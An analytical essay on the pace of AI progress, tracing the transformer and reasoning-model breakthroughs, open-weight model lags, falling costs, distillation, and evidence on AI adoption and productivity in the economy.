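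Usage records can show which parts of research AI has taken over, and surveys can suggest roughly how large the benefit is. Neither shows how much progress would have happened without AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

A company could get closer to an answer by experiment. For its next survey, METR suggests taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers about what they would give up have consequences. An AI company could take the tools away from randomly chosen research teams, give every team the same compute, and compare the efficiency gains from the methods they develop. The comparison would probably understate AI's contribution, because the teams without AI could still adopt methods their colleagues had found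 with it.

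## Case histories of two breakthroughs

Company records cover only the last year or two of AI research. The histories of the transformer and of reasoning models go back further, and both include dates for the first idea, the first strong system and the first copies.

### From attention to the transformer

In 2014 neural translation systems usually compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck. They let their system use the parts of the original sentence most relevant to each new word. This technique, now called attention, made neural translation from English to French about as good as the best conventional system.

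Other researchers took up attention within about a year. *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) builds on it and cites another team that had already proposed two simpler versions. A later survey, *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), reports that researchers then mostly modified attention or applied it to new tasks. The people who adopted the idea were also improving it, so diffusion and small discoveries happened together.

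By June 2017 the best translation systems combined attention with older kinds of network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), written mostly by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the older networks. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, while a recurrent network has to read them one after another, so the transformer makes better use of many processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and took much less time to train.

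Judged by that result alone, the discovery would have seemed a useful advance in translation. OpenAI built its first GPT model from part of the transformer in 2018, so the method had reached another developer within about a year. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" towards larger language models after the success of BERT, Google's 2018 transformer model.

The next large step was mostly scaling. GPT-3, from 2020, has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). But it has 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021)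 describes as mostly absent from GPT-2.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports something close to a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model with the same architecture and on the same amount of text, but the largest had 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples.

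Most of the capability associated with the transformer came years after its publication, when models were trained with more compute. This fits the training experiments, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, more than five years after the transformer, was a step in AI's diffusion through the economy. OpenAI had fully opened GPT-3 to paying customers a year earlier (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a later model from the same line on human feedback to follow instructions better, and offered it through a simple chat window.

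### Inputs that had built up beforehand

Growth after ChatGPT was unusually fast. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman explains this by comparing AI to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and chip factories could switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Most office work was already done on computers, so AI could take on parts of it without anyone first having to digitise it.

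Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year. The industry could hardly have grown that fast if it had needed to build every factory from scratch.

Such growth could start and stop without any change in the pace of discovery. Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's chip production and its share grows fivefold a year as factories switch from other products. Its share would reach 100% in just under three years. If total chip production grows by 20% a year, growth in AI's chip supply would then slow from roughly sixfold a year to 1.2-fold, not counting improvements in the chips. Newman expects some of the real advantages to run out as well.

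Newman's argument explains the speed of the growth better than its timing. Graphics chips, digital text and office computers were also plentiful in 2017, but companies had little reason to spend billions of dollars on language models until GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed what such models could do. The growth required both the discovery and the unused inputs, so their contributions cannot simply be added up. Newman also relies on an analogy, and a stronger test would compare AI with technologies whose inputs had not built up in advance.

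### From step-by-step prompts to reasoning models

Reasoning models built on different inputs, because developers had already trained large language models and built data centres to run them. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that large language models solved harder problems in mathematics and logic when the prompt included worked examples with intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues got reasonable results without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. As *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, neither method required changing the model, so both drew out an ability that pretraining had already produced.

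Researchers then discovered how to train that ability directly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see early signs of OpenAI's plans in a paper on rewarding good intermediate steps and in its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024, they write, every major developer was publishing research on using more compute to answer questions. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to good answers.

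The method also let developers use more compute to give the model practice, and let users use more compute to have it reason for longer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how accuracy on many tasks keeps improving as users spend more on running the model. These new uses of compute may be why the gains were visible at once, while the transformer's took years to appear. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August 2025 estimate that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer. The best capability scores also began rising faster in 2024.

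Rivals copied the approach quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published its weights (the model's parameters). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the proprietary frontier at its release, which is exactly the time since the release of o1-preview. But on the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. An updated version closed the gap in May 2025, so by this measure copying took eight and a half months.

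Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times that. One explanation is that a public success shows other researchers that the goal is achievable, so they can concentrate on reproducing it without first deciding whether it is worth pursuing.

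Most of the growth since then has come from combining the same basic idea with more compute and many smaller improvements. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, Epoch AI says, OpenAI focused on scaling the later stages of training on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Toby Ord that reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by helping them use longer outputs well. A developer pays for a training run once, but longer outputs cost money every time someone uses the model.

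### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a public record of how quickly other developers catch up. For each major open-weight release, Raschka finds the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two estimates based on the capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the index. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, which advocates open models.

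| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Performance of leading Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

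These figures depend on the day of measurement. The best open-weight model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open model had come out since.

Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 also seem inconsistent, since the frontier takes six to seven months to gain 8 points at its usual pace. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in steps. Suppose closed models score 150 in August and 154 in November. An open model that scores 151 the following March is four months behind the first closed model to match it, but only one point better than a closed model from seven months earlier. A lag in months can therefore make a follower look closer than it is. Unreleased models have the same effect. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before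 its release, so companies may be much further apart in what they can build than in what they release.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag between closed and open models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and conclude that the time open models need to catch up with the first closed model halves in each period. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in reasoning. In agents, they took 4.8 months to pass one leading model and 6 months to pass another, which is 44% or 29% less time than in reasoning. This is weak evidence for a regular halving, because there are only three periods and the result depends on when each begins and which tests represent it.

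Raschka's figures show no such trend. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 175. The AI Security Institute did find that the gap had narrowed from its level of six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer-term improvement is clearer for Chinese developers. In early 2024, industry insiders said China was at least a year behind in generative AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*.

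If followers stay about four months behind a frontier that gains 15 points a year, they must also gain about 15 points a year. Nelson and Phelps's fixed-delay model describes this pattern fairly well.

Publishing a model's weights does not make it usable by everyone. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points lower than the top open model, a bigger gap than the one between open and closed models.

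### Falling prices and cheaper catch-up

The price of a capability can fall quickly after someone first reaches it. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of getting a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. It fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 1/725 of the price.

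Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a newly reached score initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first companies to reach a score charge a premium until competitors arrive. If technology alone cut the price 4.7-fold a year throughout, other causes such as competition would have to explain the remaining factor of 16 in the early rate. But engineers may also find the easiest savings first, and a commenter pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. The price series therefore mixes discovery, cheaper hardware and diffusion between developers.

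Measuring training compute avoids the problem of profit margins. Scher estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls 57-fold a year, often rounded to 60. This estimate may be high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs.

Scher checked his figure against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, close to the reduction expected from a 57-fold annual decline. However, the newer model was a reasoning model and produced about seven times as much text on the same tests, so the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

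The critic who had blamed Scher's high figure on a few inefficient models withdrew that explanation but still considered the method unreliable, because small choices produced very different results. The critic added that newer models may be better tuned to the tests.

Scher and the critic differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. The critic's central forecast implied a 13-fold fall. A rate of 10- to 20-fold a year is therefore easier to defend than 60-fold.

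### Distillation and the gap between China and the United States

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so a developer can acquire some of a rival's capability without knowing how the rival produced it. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

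Distillation works best for narrow skills. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into smaller models. Epoch AI lists the smaller models' scores.

| Model | Parameters in use | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
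| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science, where guessing alone earns about 25%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Developers would still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning abilities.

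The size of this effect became politically contested in 2026. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3 fits the second view better. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model but was far from the only cause of its gains. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far, which explains many of those gains. *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports Moonshot's claim that changes to the architecture made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in the model's predecessor. If these accounts are right, discovery, scaling and diffusion all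 contributed to Kimi K3.

The two sides may disagree partly because "main reason" has no agreed measure. If a Chinese company has a tenth of an American rival's compute and distillation makes its training three to five times as efficient, distillation offsets 48% to 70% of the compute disadvantage on a logarithmic scale. Distillation could then be the largest single factor even if the company could not have kept up without its own research. A better test would be how much the gap widens if American companies block large-scale collection of their models' answers.

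Copying has not yet taken most of the leaders' revenue. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. At that level, distillation probably does little to weaken the leaders' incentive to fund new research. But the followers still depend on that research, because a student model gains little from distillation once it has matched its teacher.

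### What two successes can support

Both discoveries are famous because they worked. If researchers publish 100 new methods and five improve greatly with scale, those five will attract the most compute and attention. A historian who studies two of the five will find that scaling greatly improved both, even though it did so for only 5% of the methods published.

How successful a method seems also depends on when someone judges it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, recounts how Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules. A historian writing that year would probably have counted the perceptron as a failure, yet today's language models use the same basic approach. Opinions of some of the alternatives to language models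 that researchers are funding now may change as much over the next few decades.

The delay between a discovery and the large gains it produces depends on where the history starts. GPT-3 came less than three years after the transformer paper but almost six years after the first paper on attention. Reasoning models produced large gains immediately if their history starts with o1, or after more than two years if it starts with step-by-step prompts. These two cases therefore cannot establish how long discoveries usually take to produce large gains, or whether copying is getting faster.

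The two cases can still disprove claims about what always happens. Diffusion can begin before discovery is finished, since the transformer grew out of an idea that had been spreading for almost three years. A burst of growth does not always follow a recent discovery, since ChatGPT's success came more than five years after the transformer paper.

To estimate how often discoveries follow each pattern, researchers would have to choose cases without knowing the outcomes. They could take every new training method from one year's major conferences, then record how much compute developers later used for each and how soon rivals adopted it. That sample would include methods that nobody scaled up, though it could not show how well they would have performed with as much compute as the transformer received.

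## Adoption and output in the wider economy

Rival developers copied reasoning models within months, but a new model does little for the economy until firms and workers use it. If the pace of diffusion through the economy doesn't depend on the pace of capability gains, adoption and output should not speed up when capability does. The end of 2026 is a useful time to check this, because the capabilities of the best models had just risen above their trend.

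### Capability, adoption and output in late 2026

The figures on AI adoption, company profits and economic output come from different sources. Goldman Sachs tracks the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, and IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports the latest figure. Gallup asked employees how often they use AI for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and McKinsey asked companies about profits for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its output figure in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). The 2025 adoption figures come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

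| Measure | 2025 | Latest | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August) | 174 | Performance on benchmarks |
| US businesses using AI | 18% (December) | 25% | Any use in any business function |
| US employees using AI daily | 8% (mid-year) | 16% | Employees' own reports |
| Companies reporting an effect on operating profit | About 37% | 37% | Any effect, however small |
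| Growth in output per hour at US nonfarm businesses | | 2.1% in a year | All causes, including AI |

A gain of 24 index points is equivalent to about 40 times as much effective compute, by Cunningham and colleagues' figure. Over a similar period, the share of businesses using AI rose by 7 percentage points, and the share reporting an effect on profits did not change. This fits the idea that capabilities and adoption advance at different rates, but it does not measure how far adoption lags, because index points cannot be converted into business adoption or profits.

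Adoption figures also differ greatly. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, which found respectively that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Part of the reason is that firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If all of these firms and no others used AI, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56% when counting workers.

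Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main cause. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census survey, finds that weighting by employment raises its figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. Most of the rest must come from how the surveys select firms, their questions and who answers them. The 78% figure comes from a survey of senior executives, who may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

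In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Allen's figures imply a rate of just under 10% that September under the old wording. Comparing that with today's 25% would wrongly suggest that adoption had grown 2.6-fold in little over a year.

Figures under the new wording suggest that adoption has recently sped up. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of 19.8% in early May 2026, so most of the year's rise came after that. Better models may have persuaded more firms to start using AI, which would mean that adoption does respond to capability. But the evidence is thin because the 25% figure comes through Goldman Sachs, which may calculate it differently.

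None of these rates measures how much work AI does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In Allen's third survey, 35% of executives said they personally used AI for no more than an hour a week.

Profit figures have a similar weakness. McKinsey's 37% includes companies that noticed only a tiny effect, and it depends on managers knowing what their profits would have been without AI. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment.

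The figure for output per hour covers only nonfarm businesses, so it excludes farms, government, non-profit institutions and private households. It also reflects the effects of AI together with every other influence. The 2.1% rise is close to the average of about 1.9% a year since 1988, and a modest effect from AI could easily be part of it. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* cites an estimate that, in August 2024, generative AI was used for 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures imply that people are 25% more productive while using AI. At that rate, AI's share of work hours would have to rise by 4 percentage points in a year to add 1 percentage point to productivity growth.

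Total output is even harder to interpret, because building AI raises it too. According to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026), US investment in AI equipment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Spending on this scale can lift economic growth before AI makes any of its users more productive.

### More code, but little more software

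Software is a good place to look for the missing output because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools from 2022 to 2026.

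Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same year would have been unreliable because many of those developers were using AI privately. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand. The researchers also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

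The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that complete a task alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
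| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

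Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, like the one that Anthropic met in code review. Steps that have not sped up, such as combining code from several people and deciding when it is ready, set the pace. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next. If earlier output rises by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

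[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*θ* measures how much the stage depends on the material it receives, and *σ* measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The results imply a *σ* of about 0.25, which means the material is a very poor substitute for human effort. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first doubling, and later improvements in coding tools add little until AI also helps with the next stage.

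The 30% figure could understate the gain. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one release, and code that developers write today may take months to reach users. Quartz (2026) notes that the data capture only the early use of autonomous agents, which became widely available in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. The figure could also overstate the gain, because some developers may have adopted AI because they were about to start a large project, and matching on past activity cannot fully correct for that.

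The *Science* study *Who is using AI to code* (2026) finds a similar gap across a wider group of programmers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the code AI writes must therefore replace code that people would have written anyway.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such gaps to last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Each advances at its own speed, and the two expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

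Making a method reliable enough to use in a product takes time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Adoption then takes longer because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their procedures, and sometimes the law has to change too. Access alone does little to increase adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

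In 2025 they also expected slow adoption to hold back AI development. Narayanan argues in his presentation that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because each version had to gather experience on real roads before engineers could build a better one. If most AI worked this way, diffusion would limit the pace of discovery.

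Narayanan and Kapoor's position had shifted by November 2026. A year earlier, they had thought researchers were nowhere near AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now the first item on the research agenda of their new organisation. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

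Fast progress in capability is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that adoption limits innovation. Kapoor and colleagues partly explain it by describing a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. Developers can improve AI at mathematics or coding tests without any customers, but they may need experience from real workplaces to improve it at management or legal advice. Adoption would then limit progress on open-ended tasks but not on easily checked ones.

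The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar forecast, though he assumes that AI will be very capable. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. His example, which is close to Yudkowsky's about vaccine design, is that having ten times as many good ideas for drugs helps little if approval is no faster. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test, discovering it ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2, whereas halving the testing time cuts it to six. Kapoor and colleagues use the same example to ask how regulators could make trials faster.

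Cowen also expects sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheaper, and people spend more of their income on things like education and health care. If AI raises productivity by 10% a year in industries that make up 30% of spending, it adds about 3 points to overall growth, but only 1.5 points if their share falls to 15%.

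Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise productivity by 15% over a transition of about ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). That is about 1.4 percentage points a year, and the same gain would take 28 years at Cowen's rate. The two forecasts also differ in what happens after the transition. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares technologies like the light bulb, which raised growth only until everyone had one, with others like the electric dynamo, which affected growth for much longer. A single 15% gain would raise growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did, unless AI also sped up innovation.

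### Electric motors in factories

The dynamo is the usual comparison for slow diffusion, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. Generating stations were operating in New York and London by 1881. Yet David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts on several floors, and machines stood where the belts could reach them. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. In the 1920s more factories gave each machine its own motor, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the flow of work. Devine (1983) concludes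 in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity saved energy, but its larger benefit was more output from the same labour and capital.

David attributes much of the delay to money. It was unprofitable to tear down factories that still worked to install a better system, so electrification had to wait for old buildings and equipment to wear out. Faster progress in motor design would have made little difference.

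A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout. If the comparison holds, AI's largest gains will come when firms reorganise around it, and today's flat profit figures are weak evidence of its eventual effect. But the comparison cannot show that those gains will arrive, since people remember electrification because it succeeded.

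### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

AI requires less rebuilding than electricity did. Most office workers already have a computer, and a developer can give all its customers a better model overnight. Cowen himself expects AI to spread faster than electricity.

The adoption data support him. On a logistic curve like the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant percentage rate. That ratio grew by about 16% a year for factory motors between 1899 and 1919, and by 52% for US businesses using AI over the past year. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio, AI is spreading almost three times as fast as factory motors did. If every business eventually adopts AI, the curve reaches 50% adoption in about mid-2029.

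This comparison favors AI, because David's figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, while the Census Bureau counts any use. A firm can count as an AI user if one employee asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement. A fairer counterpart would be AI's share of working hours, which was at most 3.5% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to claims that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers. Computers were expensive in the 1980s, and someone who bought one probably used it for many more hours than a typical person now uses AI.

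Better AI may also remove some of the bottlenecks. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt to an existing job, whereas factories had to adapt to the motor. Demirer and colleagues' model implies that tools affect final output more when they help at a later stage, and autonomous agents already submit finished changes for review. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents by another 20%, which accounts for the whole 30% increase and leaves no clear gain from autonomous agents so far. However, these agents had been available for only about a year, and AI that could reliably review code would affect a stage where people still do much of the work.

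New firms can also adopt AI without having to reorganise an existing business. Allen cites research showing that young firms are active users of AI, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. If such firms take customers from slower rivals, AI can spread through an industry without every existing company changing. This route is less useful in hospitals, schools and government, where new competitors rarely replace old institutions. Cowen expects these sectors to grow as a share of the economy.

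### How adoption pays for computation

Even if adoption proceeds at its own pace, it can affect frontier capabilities by bringing in the revenue and investment that pay for chips. GATE also models this link.

UA.News reports that companies' AI-related capital spending exceeds $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest cloud companies need roughly $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Light use by many firms may not generate that much, since an employee who asks a few questions a week costs little to serve and brings in little revenue. A small number of heavy users, such as software companies running agents all day, could matter more to developers' budgets than the share of firms using AI, which the Census Bureau measures.

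Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of the growth comes from better chips, but much of it requires buyers to keep spending more.

Forecasters expect the large cloud companies' capital spending to grow more slowly in 2027. In June, the consensus was that growth would fall from 84% in 2026 to 22%, IBTimes UK reports, while Goldman Sachs expected about 45%. If training compute slowed in proportion, it would grow by a third less each year on the consensus forecast. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, the best capability score would then gain about 2.7 fewer points a year than its trend of 14. On Goldman Sachs' forecast, it would gain about 1.5 fewer. Developers could reduce the effect by using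 a larger share of their chips for training. The effect could be larger if having less compute for experiments slowed discovery.

Expectations can change much faster than adoption, as the fall in technology stocks in autumn 2026 showed. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reports that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

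No adoption figure fell by a comparable amount. Investors had become less confident about future profits, or less willing to wait for them, while businesses kept adopting AI.

A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to pay for computation by selling shares. After a 25% drop, a company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Anthropic, which has filed for a stock market listing, could be directly affected. Lenders may also charge higher interest if they doubt that data centres will earn enough to repay the loans. Large cloud companies can pay for much of their construction from existing profits, so a brief drop in share prices may hardly change their plans.

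It is too early to know whether the autumn's losses will reduce scaling. Data centres take years to plan and build, and long-term interest rates had already risen by about a percentage point since early 2026. If chip orders weaken in 2027, analysts will have to separate the effect of lower expectations from the effect of higher interest rates.

### Broad automation or research

The source of AI revenue also affects how much scaling depends on adoption. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary work will be worth far more to developers than automating research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research. About half of the growth came from investment in equipment and other capital, while better management, practical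 experience and the spread of existing knowledge also contributed. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work offers a much larger market.

Epoch AI also doubts that AI will automate science first. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, running equipment and directing studies. Epoch AI expects that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated many routine jobs. Takeoff would then be visible across the economy long before research was fully automated, and revenue from ordinary users would pay for much of the takeoff.

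The growth figures may understate the value of research, because other firms can copy a discovery without paying for it, and the benefit may appear decades later. Epoch AI considers this objection and still finds research less valuable than labour, even under assumptions that favour research. The figures also describe an economy in which people do the research, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI made research much cheaper.

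AI research is a partial exception to the order Epoch AI expects. It is done almost entirely on computers, and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, when most American businesses did not use AI. Developers can therefore speed up their own work before the rest of the economy reorganises. But they still need investors to pay for the chips, and investors will do so only while they expect enough customers to follow.
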